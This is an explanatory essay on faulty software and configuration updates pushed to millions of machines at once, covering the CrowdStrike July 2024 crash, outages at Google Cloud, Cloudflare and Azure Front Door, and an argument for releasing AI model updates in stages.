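# Faulty software updates pushed to millions at once, and what they show about deploying AI models

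## How one update reaches millions of users at once

A software update is a change that a provider makes to a program after people have begun using it. It may repair a defect, add a function or supply fresh data, such as a list of newly discovered viruses. Users once installed most updates themselves, when it suited them, but today the provider usually chooses the time. A push is a change that a provider sends to machines or users without each of them choosing to take it. One push can alter millions of computers within minutes, and any fault in it spreads just as fast.

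In November 2026, a severe Microsoft outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected police departments, schools, governments, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Haranas reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026) that the causes Microsoft gave included a recent update to the servers behind its Microsoft 365 office programs and a bug that overwhelmed those servers.

### How a push works, and why providers prefer it

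Software that runs on a customer's own machine, such as a laptop, a shop till or a hospital server, often includes a small component that stays in contact with the vendor's servers. When the vendor publishes a new file, the component downloads it and the program loads it, sometimes without a restart and without the user noticing. Engineers call all of these machines together a fleet.

Web services need even less, because the program runs on the provider's servers and the user's browser or app mostly displays the results. Once the provider has replaced the program on those servers, everyone who opens the service gets the new version, and users have no old copy to go back to. This ease explains why internet companies release changes so often. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large systems, puts the company's rate at up to 70 launches a week, counting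 only new code that makes an externally visible change to an application.

Providers have good reasons to push updates centrally, the most important being security. Attackers take security patches apart to learn which vulnerability each one fixes, then target machines that lack the patch, according to *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC). A customer who delays an update may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

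Changing one set of servers is also far cheaper than arranging an installation on every customer's computer. Keeping everyone on the same version means the provider has only one to support. If customers choose when to update, the provider soon has to test each patch against a dozen old releases and answer complaints about bugs it fixed months ago.

Many customers still prefer to wait before updating, and some stay one or two releases behind so that other people encounter the new bugs first. CISA, FBI and ACSC tell vendors to give customers control over the schedule, but also warn that staying behind creates its own risks. They would prefer vendors to release so reliably that customers no longer want to wait.

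### Code, configuration and content data

Some updates change what installed software does without replacing its code. A spam filter, for example, has code that compares each message with a set of rules, a setting for how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it, and a data file of phrases that spammers currently use. The vendor can change which messages reach a user's inbox by updating any of the three. Configuration, in the broad sense, means such settings and data.

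The distinction between code and configuration matters because companies have tended to treat changes to them very differently. A code change usually goes through small steps, reviews by colleagues and tests. A single configuration option can transform a system's behaviour, yet configuration often lives in an environment that nobody tests or can test, according to Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*. Google's example is a firewall rule that locks administrators out of their own system.

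Configuration changes also move faster by design, because engineers want to be able to alter a system in an emergency without rebuilding it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, built a system that delivers a customer's new security rule to 90% of its servers within seconds. The company called this speed "a feature" in a post explaining how the system had twice spread a wrong configuration across its network just as quickly.

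One product can release some updates in stages and others without them. Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike, has a component called a sensor on each protected machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Threat-detection content went from CrowdStrike's cloud to customers' machines more quickly, without those stages or that choice, and a file of this kind crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. A data file can cause a crash without containing any code if the program reading it meets a value that its programmers did not prepare for.

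### Blast radius

Engineers borrow a term from explosives for the damage a faulty change does. The blast radius of a fault is how many users or systems it harms before someone stops it, and how badly. A rough formula makes the parts visible:

blast radius = share of users reached × harm per user per hour × hours until repair

Suppose a company runs card terminals in 200,000 shops, and an update makes the terminals refuse one card in four. Each affected shop loses an average of $20 an hour for the three hours the repair takes, or $60. If the company sent the update to every shop at once, the total loss would be $12 million. If it first sent the update to 2% of shops, or 4,000, and found the fault there, the loss would be $240,000.

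Suppose instead that the update goes to the same 2% of shops, but the terminals will not start and a technician has to visit each one. Each affected shop loses $80 an hour for 75 hours. That comes to 0.02 × $80 × 75, or an average of $120 per shop across the fleet, and $24 million in all, twice the cost of the milder fault that reached every shop. A small first group limits the share of shops affected, but not the hourly loss or the length of the outage.

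Real outages vary in the same ways. The two Cloudflare failures came on 18 November and 5 December 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers, the December failure affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, an average of seven minutes across all the applications Cloudflare serves. The November failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, about five times as long.

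The formula is crude, mainly because it treats all users as alike. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the July 2024 update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and said the disruption was broad because the devices belonged to enterprises that run many critical services. Harm also does not grow evenly with time. A clinic can work from paper much more easily for twenty minutes than for two days.

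### Failure domains

Engineers divide systems up to keep the blast radius of a fault small. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* compares this to dividing a ship into compartments so that one hole in the hull doesn't sink it. A failure domain is a set of systems that one fault can bring down together. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, gives as examples a single virtual machine, a zone, and a region made up of several zones. A customer who runs copies of a service in separate domains expects at least one copy to keep running if one domain fails.

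That expectation depends on the copies failing for unrelated reasons. If they do, and each of two copies is down 0.1% of the time, the chance of finding both down at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the provider pushes the same faulty change to both copies, this calculation no longer holds, and adding a third or a tenth copy doesn't help, because each will break in the same way.

Distance protects well against physical causes of failure. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power feed to one of Google's data centres in London, and Haranas describes about six hours of trouble for services in that region. A cable fault in London does not affect a machine in Singapore, but a setting shared by both sites can. Cloudflare's *Quicksilver v2* (2025) describes servers in 330 cities across more than 125 countries, all running the same database of configuration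 information. Those cities are separate failure domains for floods and power cuts, but a single failure domain for a bad entry that the database copies everywhere.

Google met the same problem in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), engineers had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. A machine's failure domain therefore depends on the fault. A server can share a power supply with its neighbours, a configuration database with servers on five continents, and a supplier with its owner's competitors.

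### Releasing in stages

The standard precaution is a staged rollout, in which the provider releases a change to growing shares of users and checks the results before each increase. The successive groups are called rings, and the wait at each ring, which gives faults time to show, is called the bake time. CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend that vendors release to their own staff first where the product allows it, and that the team have an emergency stop ready.

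The canary, named after the birds that miners carried underground to detect bad air, is the small first group whose results decide whether the change goes further. Engineers compare it with the control, the users still on the old version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version that fails on 20% of requests causes errors on only 1% of requests overall if it receives 5% of the traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the repair programme that followed its two outages, had brought staged release to most of the company's internal configuration changes by May 2026. Who should go first is partly a commercial decision, and on one of Cloudflare's systems non-paying customers now receive changes first.

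A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off for chosen users without a new release. A provider can install the code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for a few users at a time. The code that failed at Google in June 2025 had no feature flag.

Rollback means returning a system to its earlier version after a faulty change. On a provider's own servers, software can often do this automatically when errors rise. Rollback may be harder on a customer's machine, especially if the fault has left the machine unable to start or reach the network.

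### The argument for staging AI updates

CISA, the FBI and ACSC advise software makers in general to put all code and configuration changes through phases of this kind. That advice could naturally extend to companies that run AI models, and the argument for extending it has five premises.

1. AI providers change, from one place, systems that millions of people use. OpenAI announced about 900 million weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, by the count in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. A provider can alter what all these people receive by changing the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it.

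2. Some changes are faulty, and tests before release miss the fault. Google found that new program versions and configuration pushes set off a majority of its incidents. Its engineers' explanation is that a test environment never quite matches the real one, and that tests probably do not cover every situation that real users create.

3. Releasing to a few users first reveals such faults in time to stop them. The small group has to meet the fault, the provider has to notice, and both have to happen before the change goes to everyone else.

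4. The delay costs less than the harm avoided. While a rollout creeps forward, most users go without the improvement, and if the change closes a security hole, they stay exposed. CISA, FBI and ACSC accordingly tell vendors to consider a different speed for urgent security fixes than for routine content.

5. Users cannot protect themselves, because they depend on a few providers. Cloudflare alone estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services, and much of the web relies on a handful of other cloud companies, as the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) noted after the November outage. In AI, someone who opens a chatbot in a browser gets whatever version the provider is serving that day.

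Therefore AI providers should stage every update.

The conclusion applies to every update, so a single class of updates for which waiting does more harm than good would refute it. A rule that staged most updates and listed its exceptions could still hold.

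## The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure bears on two premises of this argument: that tests before release miss some faults, and that a small first release reveals them in time. The file that crashed so many computers was a configuration file that gave Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. The file was dangerous because of a defect in code that CrowdStrike had tested and released in stages months earlier.

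### A sensor inside the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, the hardware and every running program, and any code that runs inside it has the same power. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes the word processor and everything else keeps running, but when code in the kernel makes the same mistake, Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

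Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A product running in the kernel can watch activity across the whole machine and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. It can also resist attempts by an intruder with administrator rights to switch it off. Some work, such as analysing heavy network traffic, may also run faster in the kernel.

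The part of Falcon that crashed is a driver, a program that extends the kernel. Windows notifies this driver whenever a program creates a named pipe, a channel that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave Falcon a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Falcon compares events on a machine with patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers write. The engineers write these patterns by filling in templates, which a CrowdStrike glossary (2024) likens to pre-made forms. The blank templates are part of the sensor's code. CrowdStrike bundles the completed ones into a data file, called a channel file, and sends it from its cloud to customers' machines as Rapid Response Content. The template for named pipes has its own channel file, number 291. On each machine, the sensor's Content Interpreter reads the file and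 tests events against its patterns.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. No step in building the sensor checked that the two numbers were equal.

The mismatch did no harm as long as nobody used field 21. If an engineer fills a field with a wildcard, which matches anything, the interpreter doesn't need to look up a value. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on the template, and every one had a wildcard in field 21. It sent customers the first pattern on 5 March and three more in April. None of them used the field either, and all four worked as intended. Engineers call this kind of defect a latent fault, meaning one that is already installed but does nothing until particular conditions occur.

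Those conditions were met on 19 July, when CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in field 21. A program called the Content Validator had checked the patterns against the template's definition, which had 21 fields, and passed them. Nobody had run the new patterns through the interpreter. CrowdStrike says it relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the success of the earlier releases.

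The crash on a customer's machine began when a program created a named pipe and Windows notified the driver. The driver prepared its list of 20 entries, each the memory address of a value. Following the new pattern, the interpreter tried to read a 21st entry and got leftover data from just past the end of the list. This data passed the code's check for a blank entry, but it was not a valid address, and Windows crashed when the driver tried to read from it.

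Engineers call this an out-of-bounds read, and checking the length of the list first would have prevented it. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 alleged that attackers could exploit the bug, according to The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna*. CrowdStrike rejected the claim. It said in its analysis that the bug did not let anyone write to memory of their choosing, and that independent reviewers had examined this question.

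### Why the content skipped the stages

CrowdStrike's staged process for sensor code would have delayed Rapid Response Content, which exists so that engineers who spot a new method of attack can send a pattern for it to customers' machines without building, testing and releasing a new sensor. CrowdStrike also regarded the content as safer than code. It stresses in both its reviews that the content is configuration data, not a kernel driver.

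That description is accurate, but a kernel driver read the data and acted on it. The difference also limited outside checks. CrowdStrike puts each new version of the Windows sensor through Microsoft's driver certification programme, and during those tests the sensor uses the channel files current at the time. Any file CrowdStrike sends out later reaches a certified driver without having been part of the certification.

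Running a sensor one or two versions behind the latest did not protect customers if that version was 7.11 or later, because CrowdStrike sent the same July file to all of those versions.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then days of repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The fault could affect only Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and received the file in that time. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that stayed switched off until after 05:27.

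Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. The sensor saves channel files to the computer's disk. After a crash, the computer restarted, loaded the sensor early in startup, read the saved file and crashed again. CrowdStrike's servers had a good version by then, but a machine had to stay running long enough to download it.

Somebody therefore had to go to each computer. The fix, described in GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. This is quick on one laptop but very slow when repeated across an airline's check-in desks. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and, on Saturday 20 July, released a tool that let technicians start the repair from a USB stick.

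CrowdStrike tracks recovery by counting the sensors that connect to its cloud. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, the Windows count was back to about 99% of its earlier level. That count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the fleet had more or less recovered.

### What the outage cost

The day after the update, Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. This is the best-known figure, but the company published it without explaining its method, and the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. A week later, Microsoft said it had received crash reports from fewer machines than that. Customers choose whether to send these reports, and Microsoft collects only a sample of them.

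The most widely quoted estimate of the financial damage comes from Parametrix (2024), a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. It put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, about $1.9 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion. Airlines lost the most per company, an average of $143 million, compared with $6 million for manufacturers.

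According to Cyber Daily, Parametrix based its estimate on its monitoring of more than 6,000 technology businesses, so the losses are modelled rather than taken from company accounts. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* points out that the estimate covers only lost revenue and extra expenses. It also excludes public bodies and every company outside the Fortune 500, so the worldwide total was surely larger than $5.4 billion.

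Insurance covered little of the losses. Parametrix expected cyber policies to pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because many companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and have policies with low limits. CIO Dive reported that the risk modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses across the cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which could be that market's worst single loss in 20 years. Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

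Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, according to the introduction to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The study itself is about hospitals, where the evidence is more detailed. Tully, Rao and colleagues used a system they had already built to watch American hospitals for ransomware attacks. Every three hours it probed the hospitals' public internet addresses to see which ones answered. A separate scan tested the connections through which hospitals exchange patient records.

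Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption right after the update. The researchers manually reviewed 1,098 of the affected services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring babies before birth. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most hospital services were back within six hours, but about 8% stayed down for more than 48 hours.

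The timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause of most of this. Failures of the record connections averaged six a day in the two weeks before the update and jumped to 128 on the day of the update. The address scans are weaker evidence because they flagged a hospital when unusually few of its addresses answered, which sometimes happens by chance, and 460 of the 759 hospitals showed up only in these scans. But the scans could not reach computers inside a hospital's own network, so they must have missed some failures. The study counted services and gives no number of people harmed.

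### Six findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six failings, with a remedy for each. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the new tests and release stages as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the outage.

| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed | When (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor involved no check that the template's fields matched the values supplied | An automatic check of the number during the build | In use from 27 July |
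| The interpreter read from the list without checking its length | A length check, and a 21st value for the template | Check written by 25 July; update for affected sensor versions due by 9 August |
| All tests had a wildcard in field 21 | Tests that put a specific value in each field of every template | Done by 6 August |
| The validator assumed that the code supplied 21 values | A ban on anything but wildcards in field 21, then a general check for surplus fields | General check due by 19 August |
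| Nobody ran new patterns through the interpreter before release | A test of every new pattern | Done by 6 August |
| New patterns went out without stages | A canary group, then rings with bake time, and a choice for customers of where and when to accept content | Done by 6 August, with finer control to follow |

Almost any one of the first five fixes would have prevented the crash if CrowdStrike had made it a year earlier. But all five address this defect or closely related ones, and the next serious fault may be of a kind nobody has thought to test for. Only staged release offers some protection against such a fault.

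A canary release would very probably have caught the faulty update. Programs routinely create named pipes, so machines that received the file soon crashed, and crashed machines drop out of CrowdStrike's count of connected sensors. If the update had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would have had to monitor that group separately, because a 1% drop in connected sensors across the whole fleet is no bigger than the usual weekly variation.

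Staging did not, however, expose the underlying defect. Sensor version 7.11 passed through CrowdStrike's staged rollout in February without crashing any machines, because no pattern yet used field 21. The four patterns released in March and April would also have passed through any number of rollout stages without causing crashes.

### Rival diagnoses

Most accounts of the outage agree on the miscount but disagree about why such a small mistake did so much damage, and therefore about what to change.

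Microsoft blamed the method of release, writing that a reliability problem like this can cause widespread trouble when a vendor does not combine its updates with safe deployment practices. CrowdStrike conceded this in its sixth finding. An expert named Ferbrache, quoted in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*, thought the new control for customers was perhaps the most important of the promised changes. The delay in getting new patterns to customers in the later rings is a weak objection to staged release in this case. The July patterns were meant to gather data on possible new techniques as part of regular operations, and CrowdStrike has not described any attack under way that required them within the hour.

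Another view is that the software should not have run in the kernel at all. Tony Anscombe of ESET, an antivirus company, told Geller (2026) that the outage would probably have been far less severe if the Falcon process had run in user mode. Windows could then have closed the sensor and kept the computer running. The computer would have lost some protection for a while, but it could have downloaded a corrected file without a visit from a technician.

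Defenders of kernel access reply that security products would be weaker without it. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, told Geller that a kernel driver can stop a new program before it does anything, while user-mode software can detect it only after it has started. Short-lived malware may have finished running by then. The consultant Jeff Tang added that a security product in user mode has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has an equal chance of disabling it. Anscombe also worried about speed, because customers whose computers became sluggish would turn protections off.

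CrowdStrike similarly said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could do entirely without a kernel driver. That may well be right, but even if a driver is necessary, it may not need to do everything Falcon's did. Microsoft proposed keeping a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect data and block threats, and moving the rest to user mode, including the reading of content files. The crash happened while Falcon's driver was doing that kind of work. If the work moved, the driver might have to wait for an answer from outside the kernel before it could block anything, but on this evidence the case for leaving all of Falcon's content handling in the kernel looks weak.

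The two diagnoses are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Releasing an update in stages reduces the share of machines that a bad file reaches. Keeping the file out of the kernel shortens the repair, because the machines stay up. An airline whose computers were in the first group to receive the update would not have benefited from staging, but it would have benefited a great deal from keeping the file out of the kernel.

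Some people blame monoculture, the wide use of the same component, which lets one fault affect most users. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines failed, so Falcon was not universal, but it was common in some industries. Among Fortune 500 companies, by Parametrix's count, the outage hit every airline and nearly three-quarters of the healthcare companies and banks, but only 5% of manufacturers. A wider mix of products would have kept more airlines flying that morning, though it would not have helped an airline that relied solely on the vendor that made the mistake.

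Weak financial incentives are a plausible explanation for the failure, but an inferred one. Customers bore most of the losses, and insurers covered a fifth at best. A vendor that expects others to bear the cost of its mistakes has less reason to pay for more tests or accept slower releases. Buyers can also compare how quickly products detect new threats much more easily than they can compare release procedures. CrowdStrike's own explanation is that it wanted speed and trusted its earlier checks, which is compatible with both weak incentives and ordinary overconfidence. The failure happened even though the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid a disaster on this scale.

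### Changes by the end of 2026

CrowdStrike went further than its August 2024 list. By July 2025 it had built a new system that distributes content ring by ring and added a function called Sensor Self-Recovery, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*. This function can automatically move a computer into safe mode when it keeps crashing and restarting. In July 2024 technicians had to do this by hand, one machine at a time, so the function could considerably shorten a similar outage, whatever bug caused it.

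Microsoft now requires security software vendors in its partnership programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative, to release product updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, SecurityWeek reported in 2025. Vendors have some incentive to comply because membership gives their products access to useful Windows features, such as the ability to start early and protection against tampering.

Moving security software out of the kernel took longer. Microsoft discussed the idea with vendors in September 2024 and then promised new ways for their products to work from user mode, according to SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout*. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private test version for selected partners. In March 2026 Geller reported that the work was still at an early stage and that customers might wait years for results. About a dozen companies were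 going through decades of their own code to list what each product needed.

The first results came on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft released the new platform for general use on Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products in user mode can now receive notice of activity involving files, running programs and system settings, and can block it. This partly answers Yosifovich's objection about late notice. Windows can also restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

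Vendors are only beginning to adopt it. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike expects to support the platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Anscombe had predicted that some security software would stay in the kernel and some would move out, and CrowdStrike's plans are consistent with that. Alex Ionescu, the company's chief technology innovation officer, describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep a driver in the kernel.

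## Configuration changes that bypass staged release

Like CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare released code in stages but sent data to every machine at once. Both companies had worldwide outages in 2025, each caused by a small change to data. Neither change looked much like a software update. Google had altered a policy record, and Cloudflare had altered who could see certain tables in a database.

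### Google Cloud: a blank field in every region

Before Google Cloud stores a file or starts a machine for a customer, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much of a service it may use. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own policy database, which should keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. But Google manages quotas globally, so the databases copy policy records to one another almost instantly.

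*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose checkout system failed in the outage, reproduces Google's full incident report. From 29 May 2025, Google released code region by region that added new quota checks, but no existing policy triggered them. The rollout could show that existing functions still worked, but it could not test the new checks, so a longer bake time would not have helped.

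The policy with the blank fields arrived two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June. Service Control tried to use a value that wasn't there. The code didn't handle that case, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new checks came with an emergency switch, which Google calls a red button, and the engineers had turned the checks off everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting programs overloaded a database, which delayed recovery. According to Google (2025), the incident lasted three hours. Customers waited about an hour for the first official notice because the system that publishes notices was also down.

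Google's report attributes the outage to the missing feature flag and claims that a flag would have let the company catch the problem in staging, which is only partly convincing. With a flag, Google could have turned on the checks for its own internal projects first, then for customers region by region. The blank policy would have affected only the first projects if it had arrived during that rollout, but it would have caused much the same outage as on 12 June if it had arrived after the flag was on everywhere. To find the fault early, Google needed to turn on the flag for a few projects and give them a policy of the new kind, preferably a badly formed one.

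Two of Google's other promises deal with the spread more directly. Google will copy such data in steps, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants every region to have the same data at once. It will also make Service Control "fail open", or let requests through when a check breaks. For quotas that seems a good tradeoff, because at worst some customers briefly exceed their limit. It would be a bad one for the permission checks that Service Control also carries out, because strangers could then reach a customer's data. Google plans to split Service Control into separate modules, which makes it possible to handle the two kinds of check differently.

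### Cloudflare: a permission change and an oversized file

Visitors to a website that uses Cloudflare connect first to one of Cloudflare's proxies, programs that inspect each request and pass it on. As part of that inspection, a machine-learning model in Cloudflare's Bot Management system scores how likely the request is to come from an automated program. The model uses a list of traits, called features, that Cloudflare stores in a file. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly.

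On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database to make it safer, by running queries under individual accounts with their own limits. The change also made a second, underlying set of tables visible to those accounts. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying which set to use, so it began to return duplicates. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to this query in a post published the same day.

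The proxies reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The duplicates took the file past 200, more than three times the usual number, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size. On the newer version of the proxy, the code that loaded the file stopped the program when loading returned an error, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as coming from a bot, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots also blocked real people.

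Cloudflare had made the permission change gradually, on one part of the database cluster after another. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one when it ran elsewhere, which made the outage harder to understand. Either way, the whole network received the file. If a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions and the query was equally likely to run anywhere, one file in ten would be bad, and each bad file would stay on every proxy for five minutes.

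Over a day, this does about as much harm as giving the bad file permanently to a tenth of the proxies. But in the second case, engineers could have compared the failing proxies with the healthy ones. At Cloudflare, everything failed together and then recovered together, which is unusual for an internal error. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

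An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within about three minutes of the first errors. The team did not focus on restoring an old copy of the feature file until 13:37, and did not get a good file to all the proxies until 14:30. By this timeline, the main part of the failure lasted three hours, longer than the two hours and ten minutes Cloudflare gave a month later. The outside monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) also saw errors begin at around 11:30 and spread within minutes to a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watches. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

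### Checking files that a program has written

Engineers generally assume that anything a customer types may be wrong or malicious, and write code to check it. They are less careful with files that come from their own systems. The first remedy Cloudflare listed in November was to check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as it checks user input.

The simplest check compares a new file with the previous one. A feature list that grows from 60 entries to more than 200 in five minutes is almost certainly wrong, and so is one that lists the same feature twice. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and a tight one will sometimes block a legitimate change.

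A better check is to load the file into the program that will use it, on a machine that serves no customers. CrowdStrike's validator passed its faulty file because the validator and the sensor made different assumptions about the number of fields. Any separate checking program can come to differ from the real one in this way. Testing with the real program avoids this problem, as long as the test uses the same versions and settings that handle customers' traffic. At Cloudflare, that traffic went through two versions of the proxy, which failed differently on the same file.

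The program that reads the file can also guard against a bad one. Under rules Cloudflare has since adopted, a proxy that cannot read a new file keeps the old one. If the old one is missing too, the proxy lets traffic through without a bot score. If these rules had been in place in November, customers would have had slightly outdated bot detection for a few hours, and most would probably not have noticed.

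All of these checks test whether a file is malformed or crashes the program. A file with 60 properly formatted but badly chosen features would pass, and the model would misclassify visitors without raising an error. The only way to discover this is to observe how the model classifies real traffic with the new file.

### How Cloudflare came to stage its configuration

Cloudflare already had a good system for releasing software in stages. Each team that ran a service had to define in advance which measurements would count as success, how the release would progress and what to do if it failed. Configuration changes did not go through this process. After a second outage on 5 December with a similar cause, Cloudflare conceded that changing its network almost instantly was often useful but "rarely necessary".

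The repair programme used a new tool called Snapstone to extend the software release procedure to configuration. Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it in steps and reverses it if the health measurements fall. Teams can package changes as different as a data file like the one in November and a single on-off setting. According to Cloudflare, teams could stage configuration changes before, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many did not stage them.

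Cloudflare also wrote its lessons into coding rules, which AI reviewers apply to all its code. One rule bans the instruction that stopped the proxies in November. The company expects the same faulty file would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is believable, because a crashing proxy produces errors that any monitor can count within seconds.

It is less clear how well the programme handles risks nobody has recognised. Cloudflare says that when a review or an incident reveals a dangerous kind of configuration, engineers move it into Snapstone. A review in October 2025 might well have picked out the feature file, which went to every proxy every few minutes, but would have been much less likely to pick out a database permission. Staging the file protects against both, because the permission did damage only through the file.

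Files that change every five minutes are hard to release in stages, because the next version is ready before the last has finished rolling out. One solution is to let rollouts overlap, as Cloudflare does with the system that runs customers' programs on its network. In one week of spring 2026, the company started more than 50 releases of that system, each spreading in waves, often while others were still under way.

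### Azure Front Door: staged, but too briefly

Microsoft was already releasing configuration changes in stages when its Azure Front Door service failed on 29 October 2025. Front Door has more than 200 locations around the world that receive internet traffic for Microsoft's products and customers' websites. The outage lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025), and severely slowed Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer websites.

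Customers change their Front Door settings constantly and expect each change to take effect within five to ten minutes. Microsoft released each change in several stages within that time, beginning with a small canary group, and checked for errors and delays at each stage. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a failure that began when two versions of Microsoft's management software handled a series of customer changes and between them produced incompatible data. Servers loaded the data and reported success, but crashed later because of a defect in the routine clean-up of memory that the old settings had occupied. By then the data had passed every stage and gone everywhere, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version for use in emergencies.

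The same service had failed on a smaller scale on 9 October, mainly in Europe and Africa. The safeguards had blocked some bad data that time, but engineers bypassed them while cleaning up by hand.

Microsoft's main fix was to make servers finish all the work on new settings, including the clean-up, before they report success. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expect any fault of this type to appear within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits, so a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network. Tiwari and colleagues report that Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes by March 2026.

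The shorter wait relies on a process called Food Taster, which runs on every server and carries no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first, and if it crashes, the programs that serve customers never load that configuration. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it deliberately faulty settings. It crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. This kind of drill shows that the mechanism works against faults its designers anticipated, but Food Taster would still miss a defect that appears only under real traffic.

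### Cloudflare's lost address prefixes

In February 2026 Cloudflare had another outage, caused by the effort to make its configuration safer. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them so that other networks know where to send traffic. If Cloudflare stops announcing a prefix, traffic can't reach those addresses. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when a customer asked. The repair programme aimed to replace such risky manual work, so engineers wrote an automatic task to do it.

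*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) shows the faulty line of code. The task was supposed to ask Cloudflare's address database for prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name with an empty value. The database treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix, and the task began to delete them. Earlier tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but none had let the task run on its own. Running it in one place was enough to cause worldwide damage, because any change to the address database takes effect across the network immediately.

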